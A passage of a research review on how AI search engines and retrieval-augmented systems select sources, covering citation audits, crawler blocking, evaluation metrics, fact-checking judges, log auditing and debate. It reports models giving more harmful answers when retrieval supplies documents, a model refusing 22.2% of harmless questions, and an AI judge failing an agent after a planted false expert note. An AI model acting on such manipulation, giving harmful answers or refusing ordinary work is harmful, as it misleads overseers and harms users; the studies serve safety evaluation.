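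The tests on agents probably make recovery look easier than it is on the web. Each of Xiao and Yu's worlds had 19 to 29 documents, so a second or third search had a good chance of finding the missing evidence. But the agents could search or open a document at most 12 times, and a deployed agent may do so many more times. The documents were about 17 words long and described fictional people, so an agent could check little except whether other documents agreed.

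## Which sources deployed AI search engines show

Commercial AI search engines are harder to study than a small experimental collection because researchers can't see the index, the ranking or the pages that the model read but didn't cite. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Perplexity a question, or reads the AI Overview that Google places above its ordinary results, sees only an answer and some links. Researchers can still measure which sources reach users by auditing an engine from outside.

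### How an outside audit works

An auditor sends an engine a fixed set of questions, records the links in its answers, and looks up each linked website in an independent list of ratings. Some ratings, such as DomainDemo's, are based on an outlet's audience. DomainDemo uses the links shared by more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers matched to US voter records. It scores each website from −1 (shared mostly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mostly by Republicans). Other ratings are based on content, such as those from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores an outlet's policy positions and the balance of its reporting. Many auditors also send the same questions to another engine, such as ordinary Google search, to compare the AI engine with what people used before.

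To measure how heavily an engine relies on a few websites, auditors often use the Gini index:

G = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j ÷ (2 × n² × average citations per website)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to website i, and n is the number of websites cited. The index is 0 if every website gets the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 if a few of very many websites get nearly all the citations. For example, if four websites get 7, 1, 1 and 1 citations, the index is 0.45.

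A single run can be misleading. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 80 questions to two versions of the ChatGPT website, 20 times each. More than 40% of the different pages that the search returned for a question appeared in only one run. The researchers also tested OpenAI's programming interface and ordinary Google search as substitutes for the ChatGPT website. Together, these found only 26% to 28% of the pages it cited, but about half of the websites it cited. Several of the audits below used programming interfaces, so their counts of websites are a better guide to what users see than their lists of pages.

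### The lean of news citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) uses real people's questions instead of a fixed list. The questions came from a website where users compare answers from two AI search models and pick the better one. The data cover 24,069 conversations from the spring of 2025 and 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

| Provider | Share of news citations going to the top 20 outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
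|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of the OpenAI models' news citations. In every row of the table, most of the remaining citations went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist. Left-leaning outlets were a minority but far outnumbered right-leaning ones.

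In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets had a detectable effect on which answer users preferred. But right-leaning citations were rare, so the test is weak evidence of how users would react to more of them. If users really are indifferent to political leaning, a company that trains its engine on their ratings won't learn from those ratings that its sources lean one way.

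Yang had no comparison engine, so the study doesn't show whether AI search leans further left than ordinary search does.

### AI Overviews compared with ordinary Google results

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared the websites cited in the AI Overview for each query with those on the first page of ordinary results. It reports 24,000 queries in 243 countries, counting roughly 12,000 queries twice because they were run in both 2024 and 2025. The queries came mostly from public collections of ordinary questions, and few were about politics.

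The AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning websites and more right-leaning and centrist ones. They also cited fewer high-credibility websites and more low-credibility ones, although the "low" group includes websites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium. They cited the thousand most popular websites more and obscure ones less. The sentences within an overview were also more alike in meaning than the extracts on a page of ordinary results, even after a language model had paraphrased both to even out their style.

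The study used the same queries in 2024 and 2025, so it could also detect changes that Google had made. The share of Covid queries that produced an AI Overview rose from 1% in 2024 to more than 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link this increase to the change of US administration and the new administration's opposition to policing misinformation. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the data don't show why Google made the change.

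### Why the two audits point in opposite directions

Yang reports a lean to the left, while Aral and colleagues report a shift to the right. Both can be correct because Yang compared left-leaning outlets with right-leaning ones, and Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with ordinary Google results. Suppose 30% of the rated websites in ordinary results lean left and 5% lean right, while in AI Overviews the figures are 25% and 8%. AI Overviews would still lean left, but less than ordinary results. Earlier audits that Yang cites did find that ordinary Google results lean left.

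An audit limited to news supports this explanation. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week and compared the results with Google News. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned more right-leaning outlets than Google News, and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned slightly more left-leaning ones. GPT-4o-mini also drew on fewer outlets, averaging 11 per topic compared with 20 for Google News, but its outlets had better ratings for factual accuracy.

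The two studies also covered different websites. Yang looked only at news outlets, and nearly all of the news citations had a political score. Aral and colleagues included every website rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, but those ratings covered only 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results, so the lean of the other roughly four-fifths is unknown. Aral and colleagues also counted websites rated "pro-science" as centrist, so an engine that cited more science websites would appear more centrist even if its news sources stayed the same.

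The engines and ratings differed too. Yang's Google models were versions of Gemini with web search, not AI Overviews. Yang's audience scores placed The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian in the center, but a rating based on content might place them elsewhere. Moving the cutoff would change how many citations count as left-leaning, even if the engines cited the same sources.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) audited an AI system in Iceland and compared the audiences of the news outlets the system cited with the national population. Outlets with right-leaning audiences received 57% of the matched references. The analysis was exploratory and some of the outlets had few readers in the survey, but the result is a reason not to assume that American findings hold elsewhere.

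### The same question on different engines

The choice of engine strongly affects which websites a person sees. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real search queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through GPT-4o-mini with web search, AI Overviews and ordinary Google search. They compared the 100 most-cited websites on each using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of websites two lists share divided by the number of different websites across both. AI Overviews and ordinary Google scored 68%, so they shared about 81 of their top 100 websites. GPT search scored only 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with ordinary Google, or about 40 shared websites each.

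Social media and forums made up 13.4% of citations in ordinary Google results, 8.5% in AI Overviews and 0.1% in GPT search. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of citations in GPT search and about 10% in both Google systems. Someone who asks which phone to buy may therefore get other buyers' opinions from one engine and reference material from another.

Two engines can give similar answers from almost entirely different sources. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 English queries into Chinese and submitted them to Google and Baidu, China's leading search engine. The engines' AI overviews were close in meaning, with a median similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the engines shared only 103 of the 3,183 website addresses they cited.

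Baidu's citations were also far more concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.895, compared with 0.500 for Google in Chinese. One address received 27.1% of them, and the most cited addresses mainly belonged to Baidu itself, including its encyclopedia and question-and-answer service. The audit can't show whether Baidu favors its own pages or whether they are simply what a search of the Chinese web turns up. The researchers searched from Milan, so users in China may see different results. A high similarity score also doesn't rule out a difference in slant, because two texts that take opposite sides on a topic can share most of their content.

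Language can affect selection before the search begins. Jiang and colleagues found that when users asked a question in Chinese, two recent versions of ChatGPT searched only in English more than two-thirds of the time. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six regional services. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more than any Hindi outlet. They answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. Failures of retrieval, not reasoning, caused more than 70% of all errors.

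### How summaries use their sources

Searching the web also changes how a model writes. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search and 1.5% with search, a drop of 40%. In AI Overviews they made up 1.0%, 60% less than in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search. The 40% drop is better evidence about search because both percentages come from the same model, while AI Overviews use a different model and a more compressed style.

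Words that express certainty, such as "always", also became rarer, but by less than tentative words did. For every 100 tentative words, there were 39 words of certainty without search and 49 with it. Some of this added confidence may be justified, since a model that has just looked up a date has less reason to hedge, but the study didn't test whether it was. On a disputed question, a reader who sees fewer hedges has less reason to suspect that other sources disagree.

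A citation doesn't show how much a source contributed to the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes measuring citation and contribution separately and, in data on 602 prompts, finds that engines that cite many sources don't necessarily draw much from each. To test this directly, Huang and colleagues split each summary into single facts and used a language model to estimate the probability that each cited page supported each fact. They then compared each page with the average for the pages cited alongside it.

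Google's AI Overviews drew 22 percentage points less than average from social media and forum pages, and 5 points more than average from Wikipedia. Reddit therefore appears more in the list of sources than in the text. The overviews also drew 14 points less from pages with a negative tone.

The scoring method largely explains why long pages seemed to get more use than short ones. It scores a page by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages that could match. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all the passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 22 points to 1. Forum posts are often short, so the same effect could explain part of their 22-point gap. A model might also have good reason to use a forum post less than an encyclopedia article.

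### What an audit cannot identify

An audit measures the output of a whole system, so it can't show whether a pattern comes from the ranker, the index, publishers blocking crawlers, licensing deals or the model's choice among the search results.

The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools with personalization turned off. According to its report *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most popular and trusted news outlet, while Perplexity used it in 36% of answers and AI Overviews in 52.5%. The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, The Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none.

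The BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content, and The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. IPPR attributes much of the pattern to these arrangements. But The Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, which an OpenAI license can't explain. Gemini never cited the BBC, while AI Overviews, also run by Google, cited it in more than half of answers. This might be because a publisher can block a company's AI crawler but allow its search crawler, though IPPR didn't test this. In the Icelandic audit, the national broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, was also missing from all 287 web-search answers.

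### Blocking and licensing

Publishers use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers they allow, and compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the files of 3,668 news outlets. They found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's main crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets with a record of accurate reporting, 55.4% disallowed it, compared with 3.7% of those with a poor record. This gap between accurate and inaccurate outlets may be growing, since *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that reputable news websites kept disallowing more AI crawlers between 2023 and 2025.

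If every outlet that blocks GPTBot were missing from AI search, 95.9% of right-leaning outlets and 80.4% of left-leaning ones would remain. The ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning outlets would rise by a factor of about 1.2, so blocking can't explain the left lean that Yang found. It might help explain why GPT-4o-mini and Claude returned more right-leaning news than Google News did. The effect on search is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, because GPTBot collects training data, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that fewer outlets block the crawler that fetches pages to answer users' questions. The high quality scores that Yang reported suggest that blocking hasn't left the engines with mostly unreliable news.

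Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that about 75% of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers, and that their total traffic then fell compared with publishers that hadn't. The estimated effect on human visitors alone is also negative but imprecise. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

Others sell AI companies access to their content. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, and reports that OpenAI's deal with News Corp was worth more than $250 million. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with OpenAI partnerships. They found that GPT-4o-mini ranked these outlets higher and gave them a larger share of its results than the other models or Google News did.

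This could be the result of favoritism or of differences in access. The Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of other AI companies, so OpenAI's models may cite such outlets more because they can read them. The Guardian's results also weaken the case for favoritism, because all three models gave it less prominence than Google News did.

### Separating the search from the model's choice

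Researchers can isolate the model's choice by fixing the search results. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six recent models the same ten articles for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Three articles came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth made a false claim. Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited:

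balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted

All six models leaned left in their choice of articles, with scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a model chooses three articles, a score of −0.33 means it chose one more from the left than from the right. A model's choices can therefore produce a left lean even when the search results are balanced. But the test had only five questions, and the left-leaning articles might have answered them better.

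The search results were probably not balanced to begin with. Hagar took most of the articles from those that deployed AI systems had cited for the same questions, and three of the five questions had too few right-leaning articles to fill the set.

What a system remembered about its user also affected what it cited. A one-line memory that the user likes a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A memory that the user is a Republican moved the balance to the right by 0.125. With a memory that the user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about election integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article with the false claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%, though citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. The three OpenAI models never cited the article. An audit that uses a new account would miss all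 of these effects.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about US home internet for 90 days, then replayed the questions through a programming interface to see which pages each engine retrieved. ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while the pages' own features explained 2.8%.

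What the model had learned in training also mattered. ChatGPT put brands it had learned in training into its search queries, and 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. When the researchers changed only the brand names in a set of product descriptions, its ranking of the products changed. Because the search depends partly on the model's training, even this method can't fully separate the effects of search and training.

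### Machine-written pages among the citations

AI search engines often cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines through their websites. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they tested. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

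The true figures are probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. That miss rate is uncertain because the researchers couldn't confirm that all 105 articles were AI-generated.

These numbers don't show whether the engines prefer machine-written pages, as many retrievers do in laboratory tests. Establishing that would require knowing how much of the relevant web is machine-written, or how often ordinary search returns such pages for the same questions. The audit also didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate.

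### Pages written to be cited

Many publishers now try to get AI search engines to cite them, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). Consultants often recommend adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box, information about the author, or hidden labels that describe the page to software.

Chen and Koudas found that this advice seems to work in comparisons of pages from different websites, but not of pages from the same website, where no difference was statistically significant.

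| Feature | Difference in citations, across websites | Difference in citations, within a website |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Labels for software | +7.5% | −5.3% |

Lists of frequently asked questions appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Websites with features like these lists are often popular for other reasons, which explains the difference.

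Matching the wording of people's questions was more promising. A page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question than that of another page on the same website had 15.5% more citations. This is an association, so rewriting a paragraph might not have the same effect. Any advantage may also be short-lived, because after ten weeks the earlier pattern of citations within websites accounted for only 14% of the variation for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini.

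Rewriting pages had a clearer effect in one experiment. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes software that rewrites pages ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite. Across 160 queries, ChatGPT cited the rewritten pages 48% of the time and the originals 39%. But the researchers told ChatGPT to fetch the pages, so the test skipped the search, the step that mattered most in the home internet data.

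The two studies suggest that rewriting a page well helps once the engine has retrieved it, and that retrieval depends on how well the page matches the engine's queries. Neither tested whether such pages can give one side of a dispute an advantage, because one concerned commercial questions and the other counted citations without regard to which side a page took.

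## How selection can mislead those who check AI systems

Counting citations shows which sources an engine uses, but developers usually check RAG answers one at a time, by asking whether the retrieved text supports each one. A one-sided answer can pass that check. Other checks can also mislead. Safety tests may leave out the retriever, and fact-checkers and human reviewers often depend on their own searches.

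### What faithfulness and citation scores leave out

*Ragas* (2023) introduced a set of automatic scores for RAG systems. For the score called faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into separate claims and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims in the answer

In the earlier example about school hours, the retriever returned a study on sleep and a report on attendance but narrowly left out a report on bus costs. Suppose the model answers, "Students slept longer and attendance rose." The table shows how this answer would score on the Ragas measures and two others. These are a citation score like the one *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes, and context recall, which *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) defines.

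| Measure | What it compares | Result for the one-sided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The answer's claims with the retrieved text | 2 of 2 claims supported |
| Citation support | Each claim with the source it cites | 2 of 2 claims supported |
| Answer relevance | The user's question with questions that a model guesses from the answer | Probably high |
| Context relevance | The retrieved sentences with the question | High if both documents stay on topic |
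| Context recall | A reference answer with the retrieved text | 2 of 3 claims supported, if the reference answer mentions bus costs |

Only context recall uses information from outside the retrieved set, namely a reference answer that somebody has to write first. On a disputed question, that person decides which considerations to include. If they write the answer from the same search results, it won't mention bus costs either.

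The opposite answer would score just as well on the first four measures. If the retriever had returned only the bus report and the model had written that costs rose, the answer's faithfulness would again be 1.

A model's faithfulness score can even drop when it fills the gap. If the model added from its own knowledge that later starts can raise bus costs, the retrieved text would support only two of its three claims, and the score would fall to 0.67. A developer who chooses models by this score will tend to pick ones that stick closely to their documents, and the answers of those models are more sensitive to any slant in the retrieval.

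*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which evaluates the citations of AI research agents, has its AI judges apply specific factual criteria because open-ended quality ratings leave more room for the judges' biases. Even such narrow checks can go wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges accept claims that the cited passage doesn't justify.

Detecting an omission requires a description of what should have been included. In *Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems*, Avula, Lee and colleagues (2025) used 46 topics with a target for how much attention each gender and world region should get. The regional target, for example, combines each region's share of the relevant documents with its share of the world's population. They estimated how much each retrieved passage contributed to an answer, then measured how far the resulting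 mix was from the target.

Most of the ranking's imbalance carried over into the answers. When a model read eight passages, each extra unit of unfairness in the ranking was associated with 0.969 extra units in the answer. With 32 passages, the figure was 0.770. An answer could be perfectly faithful and still be far from the target. But setting a target is much harder for arguments than for regions, because people disagree about which arguments deserve attention.

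### Testing a model without its retriever

A model's safety record without retrieval can be a poor guide to how it will behave with retrieval. In the experiment by An and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers more often with retrieval, and in more risk categories. It gave them in 7 of 16 categories without retrieval and in all 16 with passages from Wikipedia.

The model gave about 82% of those unsafe answers when none of the documents it received contained a harmful answer. Sometimes it used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a passage on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. It also added harmful information that wasn't in the documents and that it hadn't given without retrieval, even though it was told to use only the documents.

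Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, giving unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 0.7% with safe ones. Testing a model without retrieval can also exaggerate a risk. An and colleagues found that adversarial prompts that broke through a model's safeguards without retrieval failed when the model used retrieval.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept the harmful questions the same and changed only the documents. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model gave the correct harmful answer.

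| Model | No documents | One document contains the answer | Related documents without the answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |

Llama's rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 41.3%, depending on what the retriever found. With random documents, the models declined more often because the documents lacked the answer rather than because the request was harmful. A system with a poor retriever could pass a safety test for this reason and then become unsafe when the operator installed a better retriever.

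A model that reads poorly can also look safe. An and colleagues found that Gemma 7B seemed safe with retrieval, but it refused to answer 22.2% of harmless questions and answered the rest badly.

The two studies partly conflict on whether tests without retrieval correctly rank how safe models will be with it. An and colleagues conclude that the model that is safest without retrieval will probably also be safest with it. In the later study, Phi-4 was the safest in both settings, but Qwen went from third safest to least safe when the documents were on topic. Tests without retrieval seem to give some indication of which models will be safer with it, but little of how often they will give unsafe answers.

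Testing a model without documents can also miss slant. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had almost no gender slant without documents and a strong one with them.

### Fact-checkers that search for evidence

An automated fact-checker usually searches for evidence about a claim, then has a language model, the judge, decide whether the claim is true. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge throughout and changed how it got its evidence. They tested 63 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset and 55 social media claims about climate from ClimateCheck.

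| Evidence given to the judge | Correct verdicts, AVeriTeC (%) | Correct verdicts, ClimateCheck (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Retrieved in one search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Retrieved in one or two searches, as the judge chose | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Chosen by human annotators | 87.3 | 70.9 |

On AVeriTeC, the judge did less than half as well with retrieved evidence as with no evidence. The gap is probably unusually large. The retriever was a simple keyword method, and the samples were small. Claude may also have learned about some of the claims in training, which would raise its score without evidence. But the 49-point difference between one search and the annotators' evidence must come from the evidence, because the model, prompt and claims were the same.

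Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found a smaller effect with a better retriever and a weaker, 9-billion-parameter judge. They checked 293 claims, first against small collections of evidence selected by annotators and then against full collections, such as 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections. Letting an agent plan its own searches didn't recover the lost accuracy.

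Some errors arise after retrieval, however. With the small collections, the system reported that it lacked evidence on 34 claims that were definitely true or false, although the judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge gave no definite verdict on 15 of those 33. It gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but automatic validation rules overturned them.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts on more than 6,000 political claims with those of the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. It scored the models by macro F1, which gives equal weight to each of PolitiFact's six ratings and has a maximum of 1. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help the Gemini models, which rarely cited anything.

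GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues instead gave it summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so this result partly measures whether the model can copy a label. The sources that GPT models found by web search were mostly reliable and tended to lean left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They didn't test whether that lean affected the models' verdicts.

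Amirshahi and colleagues found that misleading documents can change a model's conclusions on health questions, but those documents contained misinformation. None of these experiments gave a fact-checker documents that were accurate but one-sided. The best evidence on such documents is still the stance experiment, in which they shifted models' answers on contested questions.

Some results suggest that judges depend less on the search. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with a Wikipedia retriever in SAFE, a program that checks the facts in long answers. The two versions' counts of claims judged supported correlated at 0.93, and their counts of claims judged unsupported correlated at 0.82. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that fact-checkers' verdicts often stay the same when researchers remove the supporting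 evidence.

A judge like that is less exposed to the ranker's slant, but its citations don't show why it reached its verdict, and it may not notice when evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) addresses these problems by instructing the judge to use only the supplied text and to report missing or partial evidence. But a model may ignore such instructions, as some did in the experiment by An and colleagues.

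Search results can mislead an evaluator even on a simple factual claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how the evaluator SAFE accepted a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after its searches returned repetitive and misleading extracts. Another evaluator ran a single search, read the top five results carefully and judged the claim correctly.

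An AI judge that gathers evidence directly can still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested a judge that could inspect a database to see whether an agent had copied it correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but when a note from a supposed expert falsely reported a problem, it accepted the note and failed the agent, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.70. Tools still seem to help overall. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that they often made AI judges more accurate, especially on advanced coding tasks, though results for mathematics were mixed.

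One precaution is to keep the text under review out of the search query. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the claims against Wikipedia and other selected websites. They searched only for the name of each article's subject, so an article's wording couldn't influence which evidence the judge saw.

### Random records and retrieved records

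People who review AI systems often work from logs that are too long to read in full. Suppose an auditor reads 300 of an agent's 100,000 records and finds no serious errors. If the auditor drew the records at random and the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300

If 1% of records contain errors, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing none. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n random records puts the rate below about 3/n, at the same level of confidence.

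If the auditor instead reads the top 300 results for a search query, finding no errors sets no such limit. The records with errors may use different words from the query, or the ranker may place short, routine records higher. As far as the auditor can tell, all of the other 99,700 records could contain errors.

The auditor could set a limit on the error rate if they knew how the search tilts the sample, but auditors rarely know this in practice. Suppose the selection is random except that a record with an error is one-tenth as likely to appear as a record without one. By the earlier rule for a tilted selection, the odds of an error in the whole collection are then ten times the odds among the records shown. Finding no errors in 300 records would put the collection's error rate below about 9%, instead of the 1% limit for an untilted random sample.

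A search for alarming cases produces the opposite error. Suppose 20% of the records returned by a query for complaints and warnings contain errors. This doesn't mean that 20% of all records do, because the auditor looked where errors were most likely. Fact-checking datasets have a similar bias because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look doubtful. Refuted claims are the largest group in AVeriTeC, but most claims people make aren't false.

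Searching is still a good way to find errors to fix, and an auditor can combine it with random sampling to estimate how common they are. The auditor divides the collection into records that match the search and records that don't, then draws a random sample from each group. Each sampled record stands for 1/π records, where π is its chance of being in the sample. The estimated number of records with errors is the sum of 1/π over the sampled records in which the auditor found an error.

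| Group | Records | Randomly sampled | Errors found | Records each one stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the search | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Doesn't match | 99,000 | 300 | 3 | 330 | 990 |

The estimated total is 1,190 errors, or 1.2% of all records. Without weighting, the auditor would have reported a rate of 8.6%, from 43 errors in 500 records. The weighted estimate also suggests that most errors are outside the search results, though it is imprecise because it relies heavily on three records. With 3 errors in 300, the rate in the second group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

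Weighting works only if every record had a known chance of selection greater than zero. An auditor who reads just the top 300 results gives every other record a chance of zero, so weighting can't correct for leaving those records out.

*LLMpedia* is a real case where the weights matter. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the AI judge found that 68.4% of claims had support, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were impossible to verify. To test the judge, Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each type. This is a sensible way to measure how reliable each type of verdict is, because a random sample of 99 would have included only about one claim the judge had called false.

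But the balanced sample can't directly show how many claims are false. The reviewer considered 24 of the 99 claims false, but that 24% is so high only because the sample contained so many suspected falsehoods. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's errors largely cancel out in the totals. That holds within the sample, but errors of different types represent very different numbers of claims overall. If just two of the 33 "unverifiable" claims were false, they would represent 2/33 × 30.5% = 1.8% of all claims, which is more than the judge's estimate for all false claims.

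### Debate as a source of omitted evidence

A reviewer could use a structured debate to bring out missing evidence instead of searching for it. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model judges between them. If one model leaves out a report on bus costs that weakens its case, the other has a reason to mention it.

The opponent can add more when the debaters share less of the selection stage. If both receive only the sleep study and the attendance report, the opponent can criticize those documents or use its own knowledge, but it can't quote the bus report. If the opponent can write its own query, it might search for problems with later start times and find the bus report, even with the same embedder. If the bus report isn't in the corpus, neither debater will find it.

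Suppose a search misses an important document 30% of the time. Two debaters who share the results of one search will both miss it 30% of the time. If they search independently, each with the same chance of missing it, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they run separate searches of the same index, the chance that both miss it will usually be between 9% and 30%, because a document that is hard to find with one query may also be hard to find with another.

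Recent results on debate are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed before each debate and found that debate helped people correct their judgments but gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

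*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to debate. It cites earlier papers that also disagree with each other, including *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Comparing judges with and without debate doesn't show how much of any benefit comes from evidence that one side had left out. To measure that, researchers would need to compare debaters who share a search with debaters who search separately.

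The judge also has to use the evidence from both sides well. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four AI judges 150 claims from AVeriTeC that annotators had labeled as having conflicting evidence. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, included three examples and told the judges not to pick a side in such cases. The judges still picked a side for 21% to 48% of the claims. Xu didn't independently check the annotators' labels, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable.

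One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges read both parts and rejected the claim with an average confidence of 0.96. In a separate test, Xu asked judges whether the evidence was two-sided. The two judges that gave valid results recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side.

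## Measuring and correcting the effect of selection

An evaluator can measure how much the selection stage affects a system's conclusions with a swap test, in which the same model answers the same questions from the same candidate pools and only the rule for picking the final documents changes. The result is the average difference between the two sets of answers. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they selected documents by a stance quota instead of taking the top five.

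### How to run a swap test

1. Choose the questions and the scoring before seeing any answers. On disputed questions, the score could be −1 for an answer against, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for one in favor. For an agent, it could be whether the agent takes a particular action.
2. For each question, save the candidate pool, such as the 50 documents the retriever returns.
3. Pick five documents from the pool with the system's usual rule and five with a reference rule.
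4. Give each set to the model with the same prompt and settings, and repeat this several times, because answers vary from run to run.
5. Score the answers without knowing which rule produced them, and count refusals separately.
6. For each question, subtract the average score under the reference rule from the average score under the usual rule.

The evaluator then reports the mean of these differences with a 95% confidence interval:

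mean difference ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n

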